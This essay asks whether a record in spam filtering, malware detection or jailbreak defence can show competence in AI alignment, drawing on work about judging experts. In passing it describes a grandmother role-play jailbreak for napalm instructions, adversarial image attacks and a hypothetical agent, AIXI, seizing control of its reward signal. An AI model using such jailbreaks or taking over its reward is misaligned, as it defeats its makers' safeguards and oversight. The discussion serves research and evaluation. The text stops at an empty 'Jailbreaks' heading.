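# Should Success on Present-Day Security Problems Count as Evidence of Competence in AI Alignment?

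## What is being claimed, and for whom does the answer matter?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, including when the system is very capable or when nobody is observing it. Some of this work concerns the chatbots and software agents that people use today. The hardest part concerns systems that do not exist yet, which leaves outsiders with little to check. A researcher can publish a plan for controlling a future system, and years may pass before anyone learns whether the plan was any good. Results in computer security seem easier to check, because people can observe whether spam reaches an inbox or whether an attack gets a chatbot to give a forbidden answer. One might therefore think that outsiders could judge alignment researchers, or their whole field, by their results on current security problems.

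### Alignment and its checkable neighbours

People who work on alignment disagree about what the word covers. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, defines it by behaviour, so a chatbot that a user can trick into giving dangerous answers is already misaligned. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, an essay of January 2025, equates alignment with "robust reasonable compliance". A 2026 essay, *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, separates making today's products behave from aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and argues that much of the AI safety community mistakes progress on the first for progress on the second. Resisting trickery is alignment work if alignment is defined by behaviour, but if it means aligning a superintelligence, resisting trickery is a separate, related problem, and anyone who wants to use it as a test has to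 explain the connection.

One present-day security problem is spam filtering, which means deciding whether an incoming message is legitimate. SpamBayes, a filter covered in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in ordinary mail. It then compares the whole message's score with two thresholds to label the message spam, not spam or unsure. Spammers respond by misspelling words typical of spam and adding words typical of ordinary mail, as *Wild Patterns* (2017) recounts. When spammers moved their text into images, filter makers ran text-recognition software on the images, and the spammers added visual noise to defeat it.

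Malware is software written to do harm. Detectors have long relied on signatures, patterns that identify a known malicious file, but malware writers use tools that produce variants with new signatures. According to *Ten AI Stepping Stones for Cybersecurity* (2019), this pushed defenders towards programs that learn to recognise malware from samples. Spam and malware are both adversarial problems, meaning that someone is trying to make the solution fail.

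AI models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. In a well-known case from the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, an image model correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence, then labels it guacamole with 99% confidence after a change that no human would notice. The attacker adjusts the picture to increase the model's error and leaves the model's internal numbers alone, whereas training adjusts those numbers to reduce the error.

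A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. Millière reproduces one in which the user asks a chatbot to play a late grandmother who used to explain at bedtime how to make napalm.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives two motives for studying adversarial inputs. Some researchers want to stop real attackers, such as people evading content filters or malware detectors. Others use an imagined attacker to find the worst a system can do, even where nobody would bother to attack it. This second motive is relevant outside security because alignment researchers also worry about worst cases. Carlini argues that if a person trying to make a model misbehave cannot do so, the model is unlikely to misbehave in the same way by chance.

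### Who has to judge

An outsider here means someone who must judge alignment researchers without being one.

The answer matters most obviously to employers, who choose among applicants for safety jobs and may favour checkable work without ever deciding to. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* suggests that the large AI companies lean this way because work on present-day products is close to their expertise in machine learning and experiments give quick answers, which makes the work easier to hire for and evaluate. Funders face a similar choice with less evidence, since they usually award a grant before the work is done.

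The answer matters to officials who appoint people to advise on AI safety. Australia's Department of Industry lists Liming Zhu, a research director at Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, as the country's representative on the expert advisory panel for the second International AI Safety Report. Someone in government had to be satisfied that a candidate for such a seat could tell good safety research from bad.

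The answer also matters to readers, who only have to decide what to believe. *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 article in Transformer, reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming that alignment research makes no further progress. The article itself takes the opposite view, that alignment isn't solved. A reader who cannot follow the technical dispute still has to decide whom to trust. Philosophers have general theories about which signs a layperson can use to identify an expert, and a security record might be one such sign.

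### Where the idea comes from

No published text seems to propose exactly this test, in which success against spam, malware and jailbreaks counts as evidence of competence in alignment. The idea combines several related arguments, the oldest of which comes from cryptography.

In the late 1990s Bruce Schneier, author of the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, was seeing about two new ciphers a week from amateurs. In his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) explained why experts ignored nearly all of them. Anyone can make a cipher that they can't break themselves, so an inventor's failure to break it is evidence of its security only if the inventor is good at breaking ciphers. He advised amateurs to start by attacking existing designs, publish the successful attacks, and only then design their own ciphers. He applied the same standard to his own cipher, Twofish. His team spent over 1,000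 hours analysing it, and he thought they could trust that analysis only because the whole team had experience of breaking other people's designs.

By 2006 Schneier was putting it more bluntly, in a passage that *Schneier's Law* repeats. When someone presents a system as secure, he wrote, the listener should ask who they are and say, "Show me what you've broken". He concluded that checking the designer's credentials is an essential part of checking the design. Brian Snow, a senior cryptographer at the US National Security Agency, similarly told Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, that he would never trust a cipher from someone who had not first spent a long time cracking codes. Zimmermann observed that practically nobody in commercial cryptography met that standard, himself included.

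In all these cases, the skill being tested is nearly the same as the skill needed. For example, breaking ciphers qualifies a person to design them.

*Show me what you've broken*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that carried much early writing on alignment, argues that anyone who wants to demonstrate competence in computer security, cryptography or alignment theory should first expose technically demonstrable flaws in existing solutions before trying to solve the whole problem. Its parent entry, *AI safety mindset*, written by Yudkowsky with others and last updated in 2017, recommends asking self-described safety experts what structural flaws they have found in proposed safety solutions, and whether they have shown this ability in a "crisp domain", where flaws are settled by demonstration rather than by who argues better.

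The entry's central example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an intelligent agent. AIXI maximises a numerical reward signal, and Hutter imagined that its makers would train it by controlling that signal. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI would collect more reward by seizing control of the signal from them. Because the design was fully formal, nobody could reply that they had meant something else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, turned this sort of exercise into an initiation ritual in which a newcomer writes a short program for an imaginary, unlimited computer and senior colleagues argue about what the program would really do.

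So Yudkowsky means breaking alignment proposals. One could stretch "crisp domain" to cover spam or malware, but he does not do so in the Arbital entry, and elsewhere he has dismissed the hope that "legible geniuses" from other fields would do great alignment work for a large enough salary. A commenter on the entry objected even to the narrower rule, writing that it suits ciphers, where "we couldn't break it" is generally the best result available, but is "at best debatable" for alignment, where researchers can say much more in favour of a design. A reply argued that breaking a widely used system brings prestige and demonstrates competence throughout computer security, not only in work on ciphers. That is true of security, but it does not resolve the commenter's doubt about alignment.

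The argument closest to the proposed test is about who deserves status. It was made in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023) by lc, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. "Wordcelism" is internet slang for being clever with words in place of technical skill. "POC or GTFO" is a crude hackers' phrase meaning "show a proof of concept or get out."

lc starts from an asymmetry in how people remember predictions. Nobody notices the company that suffers no ransomware attack. A warning that comes true makes its author look wise and one that fails is forgotten within a few years, so it pays to list everything that could go wrong. Money and self-selection push the same way, since alarm raises the pay of security researchers and the profession attracts people who already think security is bad. What lc considers worst is that unskilled attackers are poor at imagining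 defenders. They write attacks that sound convincing to an ordinary software engineer and then fail over some small detail that a competent defender had already dealt with. lc borrows a chess term for this, "seeing ghosts": the weak player sees threats on the board that aren't there. The security world's remedy is to withhold status until someone makes the attack work, preferably on a real product and at the least on a toy program.

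lc illustrates this with two invented conversations about fingerd, a real network program from the 1980s that told people who was logged in to a computer. In one, a security researcher who once heard someone describe memory errors at a party, and whom lc calls Partygoer, warns its developer that an oversized message could overwrite the program's code. The developer offers to make the code read-only, both are satisfied, and years later most of the internet goes down. The partygoer was right that fingerd was vulnerable and wrong about how, so the fix protected against an attack that would not have happened.

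In the other version, the developer demands a proof of concept. The partygoer spends eight weeks on it, discovers that the original worry was mistaken, and returns with a sample program that sets aside 64 bytes for a password and never checks the length. A longer password spills into neighbouring memory until it overwrites an address that tells the processor where to go next. The attacker can change that address to point to instructions hidden in the password. They agree to stop the computer from running instructions stored in that region of memory, known as the stack.

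In lc's telling, Robert Morris, whose real worm spread partly through fingerd in 1988, gets round the new fix by stringing together fragments of code that the program already contains, and the internet still goes down. lc freely admits this, and says the lasting cure would have been to change the programming language or its compiler so that such memory errors could not occur. The demonstration gave both people a correct picture of one attack, from which they could reason about the next, but it did not give them the right remedy. That is awkward for anyone who wants to use demonstrated attacks as a credential, because alignment needs the remedy.

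A reviewer on LessWrong raised a more basic difficulty: "I wouldn't even want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence!" The rule cannot apply literally when the demonstration would itself be the catastrophe. The same reviewer thought the field had gained from two years of growing emphasis on experiments, and proposed a softer rule in which people produce a demonstration or admit that they are unsure. lc's allowance for toy programs partly answers the objection. But the developer in the second conversation accepts the sample program only on the assumption that it represents the kind of mistake people make in real programs. Anybody could check that assumption for fingerd by reading the code, whereas most of the disagreement about using a small, safe model to stand in for a superintelligence is over whether the model is representative.

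### Necessary, sufficient, or just some evidence

"Security success should count" can mean at least three things:

- Success is necessary for credibility: an outsider should not believe anyone on alignment who lacks a security record.
- Success is sufficient: a good enough security record earns belief on alignment without anything further.
- Success is some evidence: a good record is more common among people who are competent at alignment than among people who aren't, so finding one should raise an outsider's confidence by some amount.

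Schneier's rule looks like a limited claim of necessity. He grants that amateurs occasionally design strong ciphers, but argues that busy experts cannot look at everything and can sensibly require a record of breaking things before they examine someone's work. An employer with a thousand applications might filter for a security record for the same reason, knowing that this will exclude some good people. How much the employer loses depends on how many good people lack the record, and that number could be large in alignment, which has drawn many of its researchers from mathematics and philosophy.

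It is hard to defend the claim that success in security is sufficient to show competence in alignment. Carlini has as strong a record of breaking AI defences as anyone, but he opened his talk to an alignment audience by saying that he was probably among the least knowledgeable people in the room about alignment. Even if he was being modest, he was claiming expertise in one subject and disclaiming it in the other. He also had a warning that the audience needed to hear, which is roughly what one would expect if a security record were some evidence of useful judgement, but not conclusive evidence.

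Of the three claims, only the evidence claim cannot be refuted by a few counterexamples. It is also easy to make trivially true, since almost any sign of intelligence or diligence is some evidence of almost any competence. An outsider needs to know how much a record of success on security problems adds to what a CV, a reference or a published paper already shows.

### People and fields, breaking and defending

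A field's record and a person's record are evidence for different claims. Carlini's warning was about a field. Researchers had written over nine thousand papers on adversarial examples in ten years, and on a standard set of small images the best accuracy under attack had levelled off in the four years after 2020. He argued that if they could not solve that problem, alignment researchers should avoid any problem that contains it. Millière similarly treats the jailbreaks of 2023 as a reason to doubt the safety of more capable systems. These arguments help in judging how hard the problem is and whether anyone is close to solving it, but they are little help in deciding which researcher to hire. Carlini's own standing grew out of the same failures that count against the field, since he wrote many papers showing that proposed defences did not work.

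A spam filter's high success rate may be very weak evidence of the competence of an engineer who worked on it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) gives Gmail's success rate against spam, phishing and malware as 99.9%. Much of the success of filters like Gmail's comes from scale. *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the large providers had enough data to train filters far better than anything smaller operators could build.

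Success is also harder to prove for a defence than for an attack. One working attack proves that a system can fail, but a defence has to hold against every attack its opponents can think of, and surviving the attempts so far never quite proves that it will. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier describes a client with no training in cryptography whose cipher his firm broke in a day. The client repaired it, and the firm broke the next two versions as well. The fourth lasted the 40 hours that the contract paid for, and the client was happy with it. Schneier thought the client was worse off than before, because the cipher still had flaws and they were now harder to see.

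The difficulty remains even when the work is published. Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defence published at a top computer security conference. The paper's own test attack had, oddly, raised the model's accuracy, so Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing a single character in the code. Accuracy fell from 92% without an attack to 5% under the reversed one. Until then, an employer would have read the paper as a success in defence.

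Schneier's rule and the Arbital entry are both about breaking systems, but most success against spam and malware is in defence. Work on jailbreaks includes both. A defence record can still count as evidence by Schneier's own standard. He wants a cipher to face years of attack by the best people available, and a filter in daily use at least faces opponents who are paid to beat it. The strength of that evidence depends on how good those opponents were and how hard they tried, which an outsider usually cannot tell from a success rate.

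## How can an outsider tell who is an expert?

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, set the terms of the modern discussion with a harder version of the question, which he calls the novice/2-expert problem. A novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other, knows too little to judge the subject, and cannot become an expert before having to decide. An official is in this position when one researcher says that alignment is nearly solved and another says that it has hardly begun.

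Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows many truths about a subject and can use them to answer new questions correctly. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and the views different people hold. An expert in this weaker sense can know a field's whole literature and still be wrong about its main questions. In alignment, an outsider can check fairly easily whether a researcher knows the literature, but can hardly check whether the researcher is right.

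### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things that a novice might go by:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what "meta-experts" (people who assess experts) think of them, including the degrees and credentials they hold
- their interests and biases
- their track records.

Novices have trouble judging experts by their arguments, which rest largely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, ones a novice cannot check. A novice can still notice when one side in a debate answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater expertise, though he admits that quick, smooth answers may only show practice in debating. Grundmann, in *Experts*, a later handbook chapter, doubts that it is substantial evidence, since a quack may debate as well as a competent expert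 or better.

Agreement seems more promising, but its value depends on how the experts came to agree. Suppose that an expert, X, believes some claim. Goldman measures what this is worth by dividing the probability that X would believe the claim if it were true by the probability that X would believe it if it were false. If those probabilities are 80% and 20%, the ratio is 4, and the novice's odds on the claim should quadruple. When a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the novice should multiply that ratio by another one:

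P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false)

If Y would agree with X nine times in ten when X is right but only three times in ten when X is wrong, this second ratio is 3 and the combined ratio rises to 12. If Y would agree nine times in ten either way, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. For the same reason, a hundred followers who repeat whatever a guru says add nothing to the guru's word. This is a practical worry in alignment, a small, young field where many people learned the subject from the same few teachers.

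Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established authorities award them to people who have mastered the methods and beliefs those authorities consider basic.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice has more trouble when a whole field shares a bias, for instance because everyone in it gains from exaggerating the results to funders. In alignment, a novice can suspect bias in either direction, because an AI company profits if people believe its systems are safe, and an organisation that raises money to prevent a catastrophe has a reason to keep people worried.

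### Why track records look best

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Judging an expert's past answers seems to take the same expertise as giving them, but Goldman replies that novices can sometimes check a statement later that they could not assess when it was made. For example, ordinary people today can only guess whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. If someone repeatedly makes statements that novices cannot assess at the time, and the statements keep turning out to be right, novices can infer that the person has some special knowledge, even if they have none of it themselves.

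Repairs work the same way. The owner of a broken air conditioner does not know what would fix it, but can tell afterwards whether it runs. Luck is a poor explanation for a success when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right drug out of tens of thousands. Once a novice has identified a few experts by their results, the novice can also trust people those experts have trained or whose work they rate highly.

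Much of computer security fits this description. Whether a piece of code will take over a server is an esoteric question until somebody runs the code. People can also be tested without making any statement. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, points out that one can test a self-described axe-thrower by handing over an axe and pointing to a target. Breaking a cipher is the same kind of demonstration.

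Claims about alignment can also become checkable by outsiders, but for claims about far more capable systems, this will mostly happen after outsiders have had to choose whom to believe. Alignment researchers also get little prompt feedback, which psychologists consider important for acquiring real skill.

Prevention is harder to judge than repair, even after the event. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a car's brake pads. The driver can tell that the new pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Asking friends how often theirs are replaced would not settle the question, because the friends may drive differently. Similarly, if a company takes a precaution against misbehaviour by its AI system and nothing bad happens, an outsider cannot tell whether the precaution worked or was never needed.

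Grundmann accepts Goldman's point about eclipses and repairs but sees "very tight limitations" on its use. Historians, mathematicians and philosophers seldom make predictions that a layperson could later check. In the sciences that do make predictions, researchers often confirm them in a laboratory, in terms that laypeople cannot follow.

### Obvious fields, subtle fields and islands

Nguyen builds on Goldman by sorting whole fields into obvious and subtle ones. A field is obvious if it produces results whose success an average adult can recognise, and subtle if it does not. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because planes rarely crash. An outsider who cannot understand an engineer's work can still trust the field for that reason, and can therefore give some weight to the licences and publications it uses to identify its competent members.

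An outsider may still be able to judge a subtle field if people in an obvious field depend on it. Nguyen's example is particle physics. Hardly anyone outside the subject can tell good work from bad, but anyone can see that nuclear reactors produce power and nuclear bombs explode, which is a reason to trust nuclear engineers. The engineers trust particle physicists and use their findings, so the outsider has a reason to trust particle physics too, and then to take seriously the physicists' rankings of each other.

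Nguyen takes this from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who wrote about how scientists judge their colleagues. In direct calibration, a scientist compares a colleague's opinions with their own. In indirect calibration, the scientist relies on the opinions of a third person they have already checked directly. An outsider has no opinions worth comparing, so Nguyen replaces the direct check with the working reactor.

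Some subtle fields have no such link, and Nguyen calls them cognitive islands. On an island, only people with some expertise can recognise expertise. The programmer and essayist Paul Graham has described this problem in design, and Nguyen's most likely candidates are morality and aesthetics. Nguyen also describes near-islands, or "swamps", such as high-end finance before the mortgage crash, where tests exist but are so difficult and obscure that for a time outsiders are no better off than on an island. Alignment looks more like a swamp than an island, since anyone can see some of the ways a chatbot misbehaves, but almost nobody can say what they imply about a superintelligence.

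Nguyen thinks expert advice can still be useful on an island, because people with partial knowledge can find others who know more. He imagines a student whose academic adviser keeps producing arguments that the student, on reflection, finds better than their own. The student's own judgement then gives them good reason to rate the adviser above themselves.

Outsiders risk what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber, which can form when people rely on experts to check their views, use those same views to choose the experts, and have no other check. Someone who starts out roughly right will choose good advisers and improve, while someone who starts out badly wrong will choose bad ones and get worse, even if nobody involved is lazy or dishonest. A funder who is convinced that alignment is easy will tend to pick advisers whose views seem sensible in light of that conviction, and their agreement will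 then strengthen it. The same could happen to a funder who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless.

The difficulty of telling who is an expert is probably the best reason for wanting a test based on security. Nguyen uses the term "public license" for a method of rating experts that everyone accepts, and argues that an island cannot have one, because people who disagree about the subject will also disagree about who is good at it. Two people who disagree about everything in alignment can still agree that an attack on a computer system succeeded. That success could settle who is good at attacking computers, but it could settle who is good at alignment only if there were a link between the two like the one between reactors and physics.

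### Does security rely on alignment research?

The proposal to judge alignment researchers by security results compares security to nuclear engineering and alignment to particle physics. But reactors are evidence for the physics because engineers use the physics to build them. If the physics were badly wrong, some reactors would not work, and the engineers would report it.

Spam filters and malware detectors would work just as well if every paper on aligning a superintelligence were mistaken. Their success is evidence for the statistics and machine learning used to build them, but not for or against alignment research.

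Jailbreaks are a better case. Chatbots refuse dangerous requests partly because companies train them on human judgements of their answers, a method that alignment researchers helped to develop. If a chatbot trained this way resists determined attackers, that is some evidence that the method works, and so some evidence of its developers' competence. The evidence is weaker if the company also puts a separate filter in front of the chatbot, since the filter may be stopping the attacks. Such evidence supports only the research that the defence uses, which does not include theories of superintelligence, because no one needs them to stop a chatbot from answering dangerous requests.

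There may also be a dependence in the opposite direction, of alignment on security. Carlini warned alignment researchers that their problem might contain the unsolved problem of adversarial examples. If he is right, continued failure at security would be a reason to doubt anyone who says that alignment is solved, but success would only remove one obstacle. In Nguyen's example, people can infer that the physics is sound because the thing that relies on it visibly works. We can't make the same inference about security, because the thing that would rely on it is a safely aligned superintelligence, which does not exist.

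The most useful feature of the nuclear example is that the outsider does not have to know how engineering is related to physics, because the engineers already rely on the physics for their own success. If security merely resembles alignment, nobody in security relies on alignment work in this way. The outsider then has to decide how alike the two kinds of work are and whether skill at one carries over to the other, and experts disagree on both questions. A resemblance may still be worth something, but the outsider needs separate evidence that the skill transfers.

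Kitcher's original idea suggests that an outsider could use security records more modestly, by asking people with good records to examine alignment proposals. Carlini's record is a good reason to believe him about whether an attacker would get past a proposed safeguard, but not about what goals a future system will have.

### Experts outside their own field

Nathan Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing when an expert goes further than that. Levy defines the term narrowly, as settling a question in someone else's field by assessing the evidence oneself instead of relying on that field's experts. Collaborating with people in another field or asking them awkward questions does not count. People listen to trespassers because they are real experts, but their expertise is in a different field. Levy thinks outsiders should normally treat trespassers as unreliable when they contradict a field's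 own experts.

According to Levy, Ballantyne accepts that trespassers can sometimes defend themselves by saying that their skills transfer to the new field. A security researcher who gives opinions on alignment would presumably say this, and may well be right. But Levy points out that it takes expertise to judge whether skills transfer, and even to judge where one field ends and another begins. He discusses William Happer, a physicist who denies that human activity causes climate change. Being a physicist isn't enough to make Happer a trespasser, since climate science draws heavily on physics. The border between security and alignment is similarly blurred.

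People can also be useful in a field without being experts in it. Grundmann notes that mathematicians have helped biology, psychology and economics make enormous progress without being experts in any of them. Whether someone counts as an alignment expert may not matter to an employer who wants a safeguard tested, but it has to matter to an official who wants to know whether superintelligence can be made safe.

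Levy's own argument is much broader and covers all five of Goldman's kinds of evidence. A novice can't tell whether agreement among climate scientists is good evidence without knowing whether they have relied on each other too much. All scientists rely on each other, and only someone who knows the field can say how much is too much. To use a track record, the novice has to know whether past successes are relevant to the present question. During the COVID pandemic, experts disagreed about whether epidemiologists or economists were better placed to advise on lockdowns, and each side could point to relevant knowledge. Levy adds that when a record is easy to read and plainly relevant, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute, so the disputes that last tend to be ones the record doesn't settle.

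He concludes that people can use such criteria to extend trust they already have, but not to create it from nothing. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, but checking the professor's credentials more carefully won't persuade someone who thinks universities are corrupt. He thinks philosophers should stop looking for better advice to give novices. Instead, societies should make sure that the visible signs of expertise reliably indicate actual expertise, as they did for trade when cities grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally.

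This objection is serious for any outsider who hopes that security records will settle who is right about alignment. It matters less to an employer choosing between two similar applicants, who only needs to do slightly better than guessing. Levy himself grants that extending trust from old cases to new ones adds some value. Outsiders can extend trust from a security record to alignment work if they already have good reason to think that security skill transfers, but the record cannot provide that reason.

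### When insiders are the only judges

Grundmann proposes instead that laypeople rely on science as an institution. They can treat members of the scientific community as experts in a minimal sense, because when science works properly, it admits trained people, is open to different views, rewards rigour and makes its members compete. Laypeople should accept what most of these experts agree on, but withdraw this trust if they learn that the institution has broken its own rules, as happened in Nazi race theory.

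This is sensible advice about the climate, but it is hard to follow in alignment. Much of the research appears only on forums and company websites, not in journals, and there is no consensus on the main question, which is how difficult the problem is.

Some people in the field worry that the public sees only an "externally opaque meritocracy", their term for a group whose members judge each other's work well, but by standards that outsiders cannot follow. To tell such a group from a clique whose members reward each other for agreeing, an outsider needs the time and skill to work through the technical arguments, unless the group produces something that anyone can recognise as a success. Proposals to raise standards by forming a highly selective club of alignment researchers do not solve this problem, because the existing members would decide who was good enough to join.

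String theory, an attempt to unite gravity with quantum physics, shows how such a group may fare when its successes are in a neighbouring field. Existing theories already predict the results of practically every experiment that physicists can do on Earth, so string theorists had almost nothing to show the public. In 2006 Peter Woit and Lee Smolin published popular books arguing that the theory had failed. String theorists could point out that they kept proposing deep and surprising mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians then proved. This did not persuade the critics, who in effect replied that string theorists should apply for mathematics grants. Yet these successes were more closely linked to string theory than work on spam is to alignment, since the conjectures came out of string theory itself. The evidence may have had value even though it failed to persuade the critics. Physicists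 also disagree about the history, and some say that the disappointment came mainly from string theorists themselves, because the theory was never connected to experiment.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun both have outstanding records in building neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems. Hinton takes the risk that AI will cause human extinction very seriously, while LeCun dismisses it. At least one of them is badly wrong about the most important question in the neighbouring field of AI alignment, and an outsider cannot tell which from their records.

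Even an honest group that keeps perfect records can end up trusting the wrong people. Huang's *Track Records* shows this with a computer model in which simulated scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, revises their estimate with some error, and predicts the next toss. A prediction scores 1 − (prediction − result)², where heads is 1 and tails is 0, so a scientist who put the chance of heads at 0.3 scores 0.51 if the coin lands heads and 0.91 if it lands tails. A scientist's track record is their average score, which everyone can see.

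Huang compared two versions. In the first, the scientists ranked each other by track record but formed their opinions alone. In the second, they also moved their opinions towards those of the colleagues with the best records. Surprisingly, this made the scientists less accurate on average, and it made a scientist's standing in the group a much poorer guide to who was right. The early records were partly luck, and the lucky scientists pulled the others towards their own mistakes. Everyone's opinions then became so similar that track records could no longer show who was more accurate. For example, if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a long series of tosses will hardly distinguish someone who believes 70% from someone who believes 72%.

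Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until the 51st toss before listening to each other. It improved only modestly when half of them chose at random whom to listen to. Huang discusses a similar model by other researchers, in which the scientists learn slowly whom to consult and the most reliable ones come to guide the rest. The problem therefore comes from scientists too quickly following those who did well early, and an outsider who only reads the records does not cause it. But an outsider who relies on the most respected people in a young field may be relying on people who were lucky early on.

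In much of security, an outsider can fairly easily wait for a longer record, because attackers and defenders produce new results all the time. Huang's scientists, however, all have records on the same problem they are working on. She says in a footnote that people sometimes use a wider kind of record, such as treating success in making electric cars as evidence about electric helicopters, and that this brings its own problems. An outsider who judges alignment researchers by their security work is using this wider kind of record. A longer record would help separate skill from luck, but the outsider would still need other evidence that the skill carries over to alignment.

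## Can an outsider read a record in spam, malware or jailbreak defence?

Even if skill at security carries over to alignment, an outsider would have to work out who is skilled at security. How hard that is depends on the area and on whether a person's record is in attacking systems or defending them.

### Spam

Anyone with an email account can see roughly how well a spam filter works, and filters were already good in the early 2000s. In his 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham described his own filter. The filter learned which words were typical of spam from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones. He reported that it missed fewer than 5 spams in every 1,000 and misfiled no ordinary mail.

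Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin had published a filter using the same statistical idea in 1998, but theirs caught only 92% of spam and wrongly flagged 1.16% of ordinary mail. An employer comparing the two results would probably have hired Graham. In a follow-up essay, Graham noted that Pantel and Lin had trained their filter on just 160 spam messages and 466 ordinary ones. A filter trained on so little data should still improve with more, so their figures might not show how good their method was. He thought their decision to ignore message headers probably mattered more. It seems fairer to judge an engineer by that design choice than by how much mail they had available, but an outsider who saw only the success rates could not have told how much each had affected the results.

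It is especially hard for an outsider to judge engineers' skill from a large mail provider's record, because the provider's size and market power also improve its results. Google said in 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1% of the mail in the average Gmail inbox. By then hundreds of millions of people used Gmail, and whenever they marked a message as spam they gave Google another example to learn from. Google can also change what senders do. In 2024 it began requiring anyone who sends mail in bulk to Gmail users to authenticate it, a rule that no small provider could have imposed.

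A before-and-after comparison is better evidence about individuals. In 2023 Google announced that a new text-processing component, RETVec, had improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% and cut false alarms by 19.4%. RETVec's developers are named, so an outsider knows whom to credit. But a filter that already stops 99.9% of spam cannot stop 38% more of it, so the figure must describe a narrower comparison, and an outsider would struggle to judge how hard that improvement was to achieve.

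### Malware

Missed spam turns up in the inbox, where users can see it. Malware writers try to keep their programs hidden, so users cannot simply count the malware a detector misses and instead depend on detection rates that researchers and companies measure on collections of known samples.

Those rates can be badly misleading even when everyone is honest. Researchers often mixed samples from several years, trained a detector on some and tested it on the rest. A detector tested this way may already have learned from malware newer than the malware it has to find, which could never happen in real use.

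In 2019 Pendlebury and colleagues published *TESSERACT*, a study of how much this matters for Android apps. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a detector's alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of malware that it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Published malware detectors had scored as high as 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Pendlebury and colleagues retested three detectors on about 129,000 apps from a three-year period, training them on older apps and testing them on newer ones. Their average scores over two years of newer apps were between about 0.3 and 0.65.

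They also criticised tests that contained a far higher proportion of malware than a real app store does. For example, a detector might catch 90% of malware and wrongly flag 2% of harmless apps. In a test with 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless apps, it raises 920 alarms and 98% of them are correct. With 200 malicious and 1,800 harmless apps, it raises 216 alarms and only 83% are correct. The F1 score falls from 0.94 to 0.87, although the detector is the same.

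Malware detectors still age quickly. In 2023 Chen, Ding and Wagner trained one on a year of Android apps, and its F1 score on new samples fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Their remedy was to retrain the detector regularly using a selection of new apps labelled by analysts. The detector missed 9% of malware with their method, compared with 14% with the best earlier method of this kind.

An outsider can ask when the training and test samples were collected and what share of the test samples were malware. Neither question takes much expertise, but few outsiders would know to ask. If a detector stays accurate for years, much of the credit belongs to the people who kept labelling samples and retraining it, who may not have designed it.

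### Adversarial examples

The record should be easiest to read for defences of image models against adversarial examples. The attacker may change each pixel only by a small fixed amount, an attack succeeds if the model gives the wrong label, and the defence's score is the model's accuracy under attack. The best attack is largely automatic. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini explains that attackers use the same mathematical procedure as developers use in training, so anyone who can train a model can attack it. This surprised him as a security researcher, because people have to find the bugs in an ordinary compiled program one at a time.

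Even so, researchers have repeatedly misjudged their own defences. The published defence whose accuracy Carlini cut to about 5% by changing one character had looked suspicious from the start. The paper's own attack should have lowered the model's accuracy, but instead raised it to 100% on the images tested. The paper offered an explanation, and reviewers at a top security conference accepted it. Carlini says he and his colleagues have written about 50 pages on how to test such defences properly.

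The record of the whole field is easier to read, because researchers have tested many defences with the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, since 2020. The best accuracy under attack was then rising steadily, and Carlini was fairly optimistic. If the trend had continued, accuracy would have reached about 90% within four years, but it levelled off well short of that. An outsider can therefore say with some confidence that the problem remains unsolved.

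It is hard to tell who is good at working on an unsolved problem, because failing to solve it does not distinguish a strong researcher from a weak one. A more useful record might be how well someone's claims have survived testing by other people. A researcher who correctly claimed 60% accuracy under attack has shown better judgement than one who claimed 90% but whose defence achieved only 5% when tested. Outsiders can make this comparison if they can find someone to run the tests. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a defence for images works.

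### Jailbreaks

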